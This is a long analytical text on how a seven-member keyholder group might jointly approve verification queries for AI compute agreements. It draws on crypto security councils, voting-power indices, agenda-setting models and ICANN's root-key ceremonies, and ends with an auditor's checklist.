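Suppose the civil-society body F runs out of money and closes. Until the group replaces it, a change needs approval from five of the six remaining keyholders, so any two of them can block it. If each keyholder is absent 5 per cent of the time, the chance of deadlock rises from 0.4 to 3.3 per cent. F's creditors might also sell its signing device, so the group should have the right to collect it.

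The group could approve a successor for each seat in advance and let the successor's key take effect when the member holding that seat has missed two checks in a row. It could also remove silent members automatically. Lewellen, in guidance published by the security firm OpenZeppelin, describes software that lets Optimism remove inactive members and keep the threshold at 75 per cent of those who remain.

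A percentage threshold can be dangerous in a small group. Suppose four of the seven keyholders collude and cut off two of the others until the software removes them. Five keyholders are left. A 75 per cent threshold now requires only four approvals (3.75 rounded up), so the four colluders can approve anything. If k stays at 5, cutting off a keyholder can only make approval harder.

Sanctions could prevent a willing keyholder from signing. If state A imposed them on the international agency D, companies in A might have to stop maintaining D's device. The industry body E might break the law by working with D on a joint signature. Separate signatures would reduce that legal risk because each keyholder signs alone.

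A court can also forbid a keyholder to sign, which has the same effect as a lost key while the order lasts. Of the 11 outside members of the Base council in February 2026, five were based in the United States. An upgrade needs approval from nine of 12 parties, so any four can block it, and a court order that bound those five members would therefore block it too. ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, considered jurisdiction when it filled the last three of eight places on its council.

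A government's takeover of a keyholder is harder to detect because the key still works. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* warns that identity checks cannot show whether a member is acting for someone else. If state A took over E, A and E could also block E's expulsion, because a change of membership needs six keyholders and only five others would remain.

The group could bar E from voting on its own expulsion and require five of the other six. B, C, D, F and G could then remove E over A's objection. But the same five could use this rule to expel A, so A would be unlikely to accept it. A temporary suspension is easier to defend. With k fixed at 5, a suspended keyholder has the same effect as one that refuses, so suspending it doesn't let its opponents pass anything they couldn't pass already. But three suspensions at once would stop all new queries, so the group should allow only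 one at a time.

Fixed terms can remove a captured keyholder without anyone having to prove that it was captured. Base divides its council into two sets whose terms end at different times. Arbitrum, another rollup, has two sets of six members, each serving for a year. In an approval group with fixed terms, whoever appointed the keyholders would have much of the power, and a government that had captured one keyholder could try to capture its successor too.

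### L2BEAT's rules for security councils

Most experience with groups that can act quickly comes from rollups. Their security councils can repair or replace the code that controls users' money, sometimes without a waiting period. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets conditions that a rollup must meet to reach Stage 1, the middle of three levels of independence from its operators. In 2026 these still include the rules described earlier: at least eight members, a 75 per cent threshold and enough outsiders to block a decision. The other main requirements are as follows.

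| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Counting members | Several keys held by one organisation count as one |
| Diversity | A varied membership, for example from different companies and jurisdictions |
| Identity | Public names or pseudonyms |
| Delay | None for the council itself, but at least seven days for upgrades that anyone else starts |

The seven-day delay gives users time to withdraw their money before an upgrade they dislike takes effect. Developers under inspection could not withdraw in this way, nor could they take back records that a new query had already disclosed, so a delay would help them only if they could object to the query before it ran.

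At Stage 2 the notice period is 30 days, and the council may act immediately only on faults that the software can detect, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. A verification machine could similarly suspend any query whose answer was longer than the disclosure rule allowed. This check would not detect a fault that leaked secrets in an answer within the length limit.

Even councils that may act immediately vary in speed. L2BEAT found that Arbitrum's council, which needs approval from nine of its 12 members, usually takes at least 24 hours because most members check each proposal themselves. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a repair completed about two hours after the council heard of the problem. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes another that took about 66 hours.

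### The council that moved a thief's money

In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from the cryptocurrency project Kelp DAO, and some of the money reached Arbitrum. The council acted late on 20 April, US Eastern time, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. The council's own notice, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the date as 21 April. It describes three steps, carried out as a single operation:

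1. The council replaced one of Arbitrum's contracts with a version that could issue transactions in another user's name.
2. It used this version to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, from the thief's address to a holding address.
3. It restored the original contract.

Only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could then release the money. Several people who replied to the notice supported the action but objected that no published criteria limited the power. One pointed out that the council had shown it could act in the name of any user.

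According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), the token holders voted 91 per cent in favour of releasing the money to a recovery fund. By then, however, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had obtained an order restricting the transfer, because suspected North Korean hackers had briefly held the money. The council had frozen the money in one operation, but according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order*, the proposal to release it still faced about 35 days of further voting and waiting periods.

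The council used its emergency powers again on 30 October, to freeze assets from the Binance theft. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* describes a proposal to return them through a similar temporary change to the contract. Binance, which would receive the money, offered to cover the council members' legal costs without limit. An approval group should pay such costs from its own funds, or its members may favour whoever pays them. By early December the vote had passed the required 150 million tokens in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

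### Stopping a query without taking over the group

An approval group faces a similar choice. Suppose a query that runs every day turns out to disclose a developer's trade secrets. If a repair took 35 days, the query would leak them 35 times. A small group with the power to replace the query could stop the leak within hours, but it could also install a query of its own. If keyholders found the ordinary process slow, they might start sending routine changes through the emergency one, and the small group would then decide those too.

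Urgency also makes people easier to deceive. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could create an emergency to rush a council into signing something harmful. Bybit's signers approved the wrong transaction even on an ordinary working day. Keyholders with an hour to stop a leak would have less time to rebuild the code and compare hashes.

| Limit on the fast route | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
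|---|---|---|
| Power to suspend but not to add | Emergency queries that extract new data | A suspension that hides a violation |
| Automatic expiry | A small group stopping inspection permanently | The same group suspending the query again |
| Later ratification | Emergency changes becoming permanent without wider consent | Harm that no later vote can undo |

The first limit is the most important for verification queries, because a suspension discloses nothing. Buterin suggests letting any single member of a rollup's council delay withdrawals by one or two weeks so that the others have time to act. An approval group could let any keyholder suspend a query for 14 days. When the suspension ended, the query would also cover the missed period if the developer had kept its log.

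The power to pause a query would be safer with the keyholders than with the developer being inspected. L2BEAT recommends letting a rollup's operator pause it, because a council that checks everything carefully is slow. But a rollup's operator normally wants its system to run, while a developer that has broken the limit would want the query to stop. The developer could instead have an urgent way to report leaks to the keyholders.

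The length of a suspension matters too. Optimism's foundation can pause its system for up to six months, although the council can end the pause early and must approve any repeat. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations took 116 days, so a developer could start and finish one during a six-month suspension without anyone finding out until the training was over. L2BEAT points out that a ban on indefinite pauses would still permit one of a million years, so the rules need a definite maximum.

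After a suspension expires, there must also be a waiting period before the next one, as L2BEAT requires of small groups that can pause a rollup. If a suspension lasts p days and the waiting period is c days, the query can be suspended for at most p/(p + c) of the time, which is about 16 per cent for a 14-day suspension and a 76-day waiting period. The waiting period must apply to the query, not to each keyholder. Otherwise the seven keyholders could take turns, and their 98 days of suspensions would fill the 90-day cycle.

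Ratification works well for suspensions and emergency software patches. Both could lapse after 14 days unless five keyholders approved keeping them in place. Arbitrum's constitution also requires its Security Council to justify emergency actions afterwards. The council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* did this for a software upgrade in September 2024. Ratification would come too late for an emergency query, because a rival would already have read the answer.

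A power that only stops queries does not help in an emergency that requires a new one, for example when there is evidence that a developer is hiding a dangerous training run. The group could have five keyholders review and sign an emergency query in advance. Any three could then activate it for a single run, but they could not change it. The group would have to limit how often they could do this, perhaps to once a year, because a query that is safe to run once may reveal far more if keyholders can run it every week.

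## Testing whether the power to set rules is shared

The main argument for joint approval is that it decentralises rule-setting. No party can change a verification query alone, so all the keyholders appear to share the power to decide what the queries ask. This conclusion depends on four premises:

- The keyholders are independent of one another.
- Each keyholder can affect whether a change passes.
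- The keyholders control what is proposed as well as what passes.
- Nobody can change the queries without the keyholders.

A scheme can have flawless cryptography and still fail all four.

### Counting decisive votes

The second premise is the easiest to measure. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by how often its vote decides the result. Applying his method to the approval group starts with listing every possible coalition, meaning a set of keyholders who approve. Each of the seven keyholders can approve or refuse, so there are 2^7 = 128 coalitions, including the empty one.

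Under the plain five-of-seven rule, 29 of the 128 possible coalitions can pass a change, of which 21 have five members, seven have six and one has all seven. State A's vote is decisive when exactly four of the other six keyholders approve, which can happen in 15 ways. The same is true of every other keyholder, so each has 15 of the 105 decisive votes, or one-seventh of the Banzhaf power.

If states A and B must both be among the five, a winning coalition needs both of them and at least three of the other five keyholders, which leaves 16 possible coalitions. A and B are each decisive in all 16. Each of the other five, such as the agency D, is decisive only when A, B and exactly two of the remaining four approve, which can happen in six ways. The total is 2 × 16 + 5 × 6 = 62 decisive votes. A and B have 26 per cent each, and the others have about 10 per cent each.

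A single figure for power does not distinguish between the power to block a change and the power to get one passed. The sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. His measure of blocking power is the share of winning coalitions that would fail if a given member left. His measure of the power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if that member joined. He also measured how easily the whole group can act, as the share of all coalitions that win.

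| | Any five of seven | Five of seven, including A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions that can pass a change | 29 of 128 (23%) | 16 of 128 (12.5%) |
| Banzhaf share of A or B | 14% | 26% |
| Banzhaf share of each other keyholder | 14% | 10% |
| Blocking power of A or B | 52% | 100% |
| Blocking power of each other keyholder | 52% | 38% |
| Power of A or B to initiate | 15% | 14% |
| Power of each other keyholder to initiate | 15% | 5% |

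The veto nearly doubles A's blocking power but makes A slightly less able to get a change passed, because A now also needs B's approval. The other five keyholders lose on both measures, and their power to initiate falls by about two-thirds. A negotiator who looked only at the Banzhaf shares would see that A had gained power, but not that the gain came entirely from blocking power.

### Passing a query without civil society

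These measures treat every coalition as equally likely, as if each keyholder decided by coin toss, but keyholders have lasting interests, so some coalitions will form repeatedly.

Under the plain rule, the civil-society bodies F and G together have two-sevenths of the Banzhaf power. But A, B, C, D and E can pass any query with their five votes, even if F and G both oppose it. If those five agree privately on how to vote before each vote, F and G never affect the result.

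The parties could require the approval of at least one civil-society body. This removes only one winning coalition, A to E, and leaves 28. F and G now have 16 decisive votes each and the others 14 each, so the Banzhaf share of each civil-society body rises only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, even though the new rule prevents the outcome that F and G fear most. It is therefore worth listing the likely coalitions as well as calculating the index.

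### When seven keys amount to five voters

The indices also assume that each keyholder decides independently. Suppose state A can direct the industry body E and the civil-society body F. There are then five voters, and A has three of the seven votes. Five voters can form 32 coalitions, 11 of which have the required five votes.

A's bloc is decisive in all 11 winning coalitions, and each of the other four voters is decisive in three. The bloc therefore has 11 of the 23 decisive votes, or 48 per cent, and a veto. Going by the official list of members, A would have 14 per cent. In the Ronin theft, one company's systems could produce all five signatures required for a withdrawal, so by this measure the company had all the power and the other validators had none.

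The calculation is the same if A, B and E take no orders from each other but always want the same thing, although the remedy is different. If A controls another keyholder, replacing that keyholder restores an independent vote. Keyholders who honestly agree are entitled to vote together, so in that case the parties should ask whether the membership gives too many places to one kind of interest.

### Who writes the proposal

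Keyholders vote on the proposals put to them, so whoever writes the proposals can greatly influence the result without any extra votes. In a 1978 model by the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, an agency that wants a large budget offers voters one figure to accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed in advance. The agency can get more than the voters would have chosen, because they compare its offer only with the fallback.

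Suppose each keyholder has an ideal level of disclosure on a scale from 0, where the queries reveal nothing, to 10, where they reveal the whole log. Each keyholder prefers whichever result is closer to its ideal, and accepts a proposal if indifferent.

| Keyholder | A | B | E | C | D | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred level of disclosure | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

An increase in disclosure needs five approvals. The four keyholders most in favour are G, F, D and C, so the fifth approval has to come from E, whose view decides the result. E's ideal is 4. If the default is 2, which is two points below that ideal, E will accept anything up to 6. If the default is 0, which is four points below, E will accept anything up to 8.

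G wants 9, so when it writes the proposal, it asks for 6 if the default is 2 and 8 if the default is 0. The worse default strengthens G, even though nobody's preferences or votes have changed.

| Who writes the only proposal | Result if the default is 0 | Result if the default is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| G | 8 | 6 |

With a default of 0, the same seven keyholders and the same threshold can produce a result of 2, 4 or 8, depending on who writes the proposal. In each case, every keyholder has one-seventh of the power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

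A default of 0 represents queries that stop unless someone renews them, and a default of 2 represents a modest query that continues. The choice of default therefore affects both who gains from writing the proposals and who gains from delay.

A keyholder that controls the agenda can also do nothing. If the default is 2 and only A may make proposals, A will leave the current query alone. Even if the other six all preferred a more revealing query, there would be no vote and no recorded refusal for them to criticise.

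The first query matters for a similar reason. A reduction in disclosure also needs five approvals, and the fifth keyholder to favour one is D, whose ideal is 7. Any level from 4 to 7 is therefore stuck, because E blocks any increase and D blocks any reduction. If the founders start at 7, the three most secretive keyholders can't lower it. With a threshold of four, C would decide both kinds of change, and only a starting level of 6 would be stuck.

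The model makes the strong assumptions that the proposer makes a single offer and knows what everyone wants. In practice, E could reject 8 and wait for a better offer, or pretend to prefer 3. If A, B and E had the right to make proposals, they could also propose a reduction from 8 to 6 later, which C and D would accept. But the reduction wouldn't recover the records that the query had already disclosed.

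Letting the keyholders amend a draft by simple majority before the final vote can weaken the proposer. C is in the middle of the seven, so 6 beats any other level in a majority vote. E then accepts 6 under either default, and the result no longer depends on who wrote the first draft. The amendment stage works only if keyholders vote sincerely both then and in the final vote. If the default is 2, A and B might vote for an extreme amendment so that E rejects the whole proposal.

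The group could also let every keyholder submit two proposals a year and guarantee each proposal a vote within 90 days. Reviewing up to 14 proposals a year would strain the smaller keyholders, so a lower limit might be better. A published record of withdrawn drafts would show which questions never reached a vote.

### The internet's root key

The internet's naming system is a useful test case because it has involved outside keyholders since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, is a file that lists domains such as .org and .uk. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the data in transit.

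The non-profit ICANN coordinates the system. Its affiliate PTI operates the root key, which signs other keys, and the US company Verisign operates a second key, which signs the rest of the zone. The root key is inside hardware modules in safes at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven outside keyholders, and three of them must take part before a module will sign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), a statement of the operator's practices, says the keyholders come from organisations unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

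They do not hold pieces of the root key. Each has an ordinary metal key to a deposit box at the site, and the box contains a smartcard that helps switch on the module. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign engineer, describes how the participants use the cards:

1. A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
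2. At the ceremony, the keyholders' cards activate the module.
3. The signing program displays the file's hash as a list of words. A Verisign representative reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares the two lists.
4. If they match, the ceremony administrator tells the program to sign.

This defends well against a substituted file, the trick that fooled Bybit's signers. However, the keyholders confirm only that Verisign's file arrived unchanged, and they have no part in deciding what it should contain.

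| Decision | Who makes it | What the outside keyholders do |
|---|---|---|
| Which records the root zone contains | Domain operators ask for changes, PTI checks them and Verisign makes them | Nothing |
| Which keys go forward for signature | Verisign prepares the file | Compare its hash |
| Whether to use the root key | PTI and ICANN staff, with three outside keyholders | Help activate it and witness its use |
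| What the ceremony's rules are | A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives | Comment |
| Who the outside keyholders are | The organiser | Apply |

The committee in the fourth row is the Policy Management Authority. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) gives votes to the committee's chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments. A decision needs approval from at least 75 per cent of them, or six of the eight. None of the outside keyholders has a vote. The members have equal votes, but the chair has more control of the agenda because the chair decides whether to hold a meeting, when to call a vote and which suggestions from the public the committee should discuss.

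The committee also decides how much notice a change needs. Under ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), it may make minor amendments without notice and has "sole discretion" over which amendments are minor.

The organiser chooses the keyholders too. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* says that IANA selects them from people who submit a statement of interest, and may dismiss any who miss a full year of ceremonies. It can also make them retire after five years. An organiser could use these powers to get compliant keyholders, although the selection criteria include integrity, open-mindedness and a wide spread of countries and cultures.

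The keyholders could protest by refusing to take part, but the threshold makes this difficult. Stopping the work at one site requires five of its seven keyholders to refuse, and stopping it at both sites requires ten of the 14. Each member has the same Banzhaf share under a three-of-seven rule as under a five-of-seven rule, but Coleman's blocking power is only 15 per cent under three-of-seven, compared with 52 per cent under five-of-seven. A successful boycott would also stop all signing. The keyholders cannot approve most of a file and reject one entry.

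The ceremony still suits the tasks it gives the keyholders who attend. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks them to guard their deposit-box keys, watch the ceremony and tell the wider community whether the staff conducted it properly. ICANN also consults the public on larger questions. Its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), for example, invited comments on changing the type of signature the root key uses. An early proposal for the root would have gone further by dividing the key operator's duties among two or more organisations that each held a share of the key.

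### How independent the root's keyholders are

According to IANA's 2020 statement, the chance of finding enough dishonest people to misuse the key is less than one in a million if 5 per cent of the participants are dishonest. The calculation uses the binomial formula, which assumes that whether one participant is dishonest does not depend on whether others are.

Some of the people needed for a ceremony share an employer. Besides three outside keyholders, a ceremony needs an administrator, an internal witness and two people who control the safes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the organiser turns dishonest, and that it can then direct all four. The chance that at least three of the seven outside keyholders are also dishonest is 0.38 per cent. Multiplying the two gives about 190 in a million, far above the published limit. Misuse is still much less likely than the 5 per cent it would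 be if the organiser did not need the outside keyholders.

Location is another shared risk. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the keyholders are deliberately spread around the world to reduce risk. But in April 2020, three of the seven keyholders for the Virginia site were based in the United States, exactly the number needed for a ceremony. Both sites, Verisign and ICANN's head office are also in the United States, so one country's courts could reach everyone required. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 12 replacements in reserve, five of them in the United States.

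### The ceremony of April 2020

The fourth premise, that nobody can go around the keyholders, came under strain during the COVID-19 pandemic. ICANN had planned a ceremony in Virginia for 23 April 2020, but most of the keyholders could not travel. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), a resolution of its board, set out four options in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
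2. Hold it with only the keyholders based in the United States.
3. Hold it in California with a minimum of staff and without the required outside keyholders in the room.
4. Stop signing the root zone.

The president of PTI would decide when to give up on the first option, the president of ICANN on the second, and ICANN's board on the third. The internal committee had amended the ceremony's rules on 6 April to allow these options, and the board approved the plan on 16 April. ICANN consulted the keyholders, its auditor and several technical groups, but had no formal duty to invite public comment.

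The staff still needed the smartcards in the deposit boxes, and one option was to drill the boxes open. In a reply on a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the cards without their holders present "will shatter confidence" in the arrangement. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN decided against drilling after trouble with a safe in February, and asked keyholders to mail their keys instead. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four did so and staff acted as their surrogates.

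The ceremony took place on the planned date, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that keys were signed for three quarters instead of the usual one, so no other ceremony was needed until about February 2021. The outside keyholders therefore had no opportunity to withhold their cooperation for most of a year. An approval group that signed several renewals in advance would give up its leverage in the same way.

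This does not appear to have been a seizure of power. The four keyholders agreed to send their keys, and the plan provided for an auditor and a live broadcast during which viewers could raise concerns. But for a time the staff had enough keys to activate the module without an outsider in the room. A dishonest organiser would have needed no outside accomplice, though it would have had to avoid being noticed on camera.

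Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain why the keyholders had little room to bargain. According to the board's resolution, without a ceremony the signature checks would have started to fail in July 2020, causing widespread failures in the naming system. The organiser wrote the procedures, and almost any workable procedure was better than that outcome.

The power to depart from the rules also remained after that ceremony. IANA's November 2020 statement allows departures from its controls during a disaster, provided they are no wider than necessary and the operator's management consents. The clause doesn't require the outside keyholders' consent.

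The fourth premise would also fail if the chip maker could bypass the approval group's signatures, or if the group's emergency committee could install its own query.

### Pressure from outside the vote

A keyholder can be legally independent, control its own device and have the right to make proposals, but still sign under pressure because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. The machine will accept that signature as valid.

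Chip supply is one source of pressure. If state A controls exports of advanced chips, it can threaten to delay deliveries to the small states in C unless C approves a query. The threat is stronger if the chips need permission to keep running. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that work only with a signed operating licence from the government where they are used, and warn that a government could abuse this power. They suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so the chips would stop only if all of them refused.

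Money can have the same effect. The civil-society body F might get 60 per cent of its budget from a foundation in state A. Nobody has to give F an order, because its director knows that a refusal could put that funding at risk. A common fund would help if it guaranteed each keyholder's budget for several years and no single contributor could cut off a keyholder's money. The root keyholders are unpaid volunteers, though their travel can be paid for. They therefore have less to lose by speaking out, but the role is limited to people who can spare the time.

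Sanctions and control of buildings can prevent a keyholder from taking part. In its resolution, ICANN considered the risk that a government or the company housing its equipment would close the sites during the pandemic. ICANN therefore discussed special guidance with the US government. The landlord of a data centre used by an approval group could similarly stop a query without holding a key.

Hiding the signers' names gives limited protection. If a query passes and A and B know that they both refused it, they also know that the other five approved. A state that knows only of its own refusal can tell that at most one of the other six also refused. Secrecy protects keyholders better when a proposal fails, because the number who refused could be three or more.

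Withdrawal is the most powerful form of pressure, and it belongs mainly to the states with large AI developers. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would abandon an agreement and race to develop AI. The agreement is worth 1 to each of two rival blocs. Winning a race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is d, and the first to leave wins with probability p when there is no catastrophe, leaving is worth

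W × (1 − d) × p.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a 60 per cent chance of winning makes leaving worth 0.81, so A would rather stay. With an 80 per cent chance, leaving is worth 1.08, and A's threat to leave is credible. B would then get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 instead of 1, so it has a strong reason to approve whatever A wants.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement even if the first to leave had a 75 per cent chance of winning. By their own formula this just fails, because leaving is worth 1.01 and staying is worth 1. The chance of winning would have to be about 74 per cent or lower, or the risk slightly above 11 per cent. They describe the model as simplistic, and the real values are unknown, so this small error matters less than how the result depends on each value.

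A and C each have one vote in the plain five-of-seven group, but C's departure would hardly affect a race between A and B, so A and C don't have equal bargaining power. The parties can reduce A's advantage by detecting a withdrawal quickly, because a shorter head start brings p closer to 50 per cent, where leaving is worth only 0.68.

### What a bare veto still achieves

Someone who accepts all these criticisms could still make a narrower case for joint approval. It prevents one party from expanding a query alone, even if that party writes every proposal and has most of the money, as long as a blocking group can refuse and the machine enforces the refusal.

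In the disclosure example, G would set the level at 9 if it held the only key. If it needs four other approvals and the default is 2, it can get no more than 6. If the default is 4, E's ideal, G can't raise the level at all. A veto combined with a good default can therefore protect a developer's secrets fairly well, even when the keyholders can't influence what is proposed.

The root key supports this argument too. Normally, ICANN's staff can't activate the key without three outsiders, unless they break into the deposit boxes or get the cards some other way. In 2020 the organiser had to explain its plans, consult people and ask keyholders for their keys, all of which a sole keyholder could have skipped.

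This defence applies much better to some parties than to others. A and B mainly want to keep their developers' records private, so the power to refuse queries gives them most of what they need. F and G may want to know whether developers are splitting large projects to avoid the limit, and they can't learn that by refusing queries. For them, sharing the power to set rules has to include the right to put a question to a vote and a realistic chance of finding four allies.

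A party must also be able to use its veto under outside pressure. If A can make C sign by threatening C's chip supply, the veto doesn't protect C from A, though it may still protect C from a weaker party.

### A checklist for auditors

An auditor could ask these questions about any scheme that is said to share the power to set rules. Few of them can be answered from the official list of keyholders, so the auditor should ask for evidence such as contracts, funding records and a demonstration on the machine.

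| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How many keys can each government, employer, funder or supplier reach? | One of them can reach more than n − k keys without an agreed veto |
| Which coalitions are likely to form, and whom can they ignore? | The same members can pass every change without civil society |
| Who can put a query to a vote, and how soon must the vote take place? | One party writes all the proposals or can leave them waiting |
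| What happens if nothing passes, and who prefers that result? | The proposer gains from a default that harms the others |
| Who appoints, pays and dismisses the keyholders? | The organiser can replace a keyholder that refuses |
| Who can amend the approval rules, including those for emergencies? | A committee can do so without the keyholders' votes |
| Who has custody of the devices, cards and backups? | One organisation could assemble k approvals by opening its own safe |
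| Can anyone make the machine run an unsigned query? | The manufacturer's or operator's key still works |
| What would each keyholder lose by refusing? | It depends on another party for chips, money or legal permission |
| Has the weakest keyholder ever changed or stopped a proposal? | Every proposal has passed as its author first wrote it |
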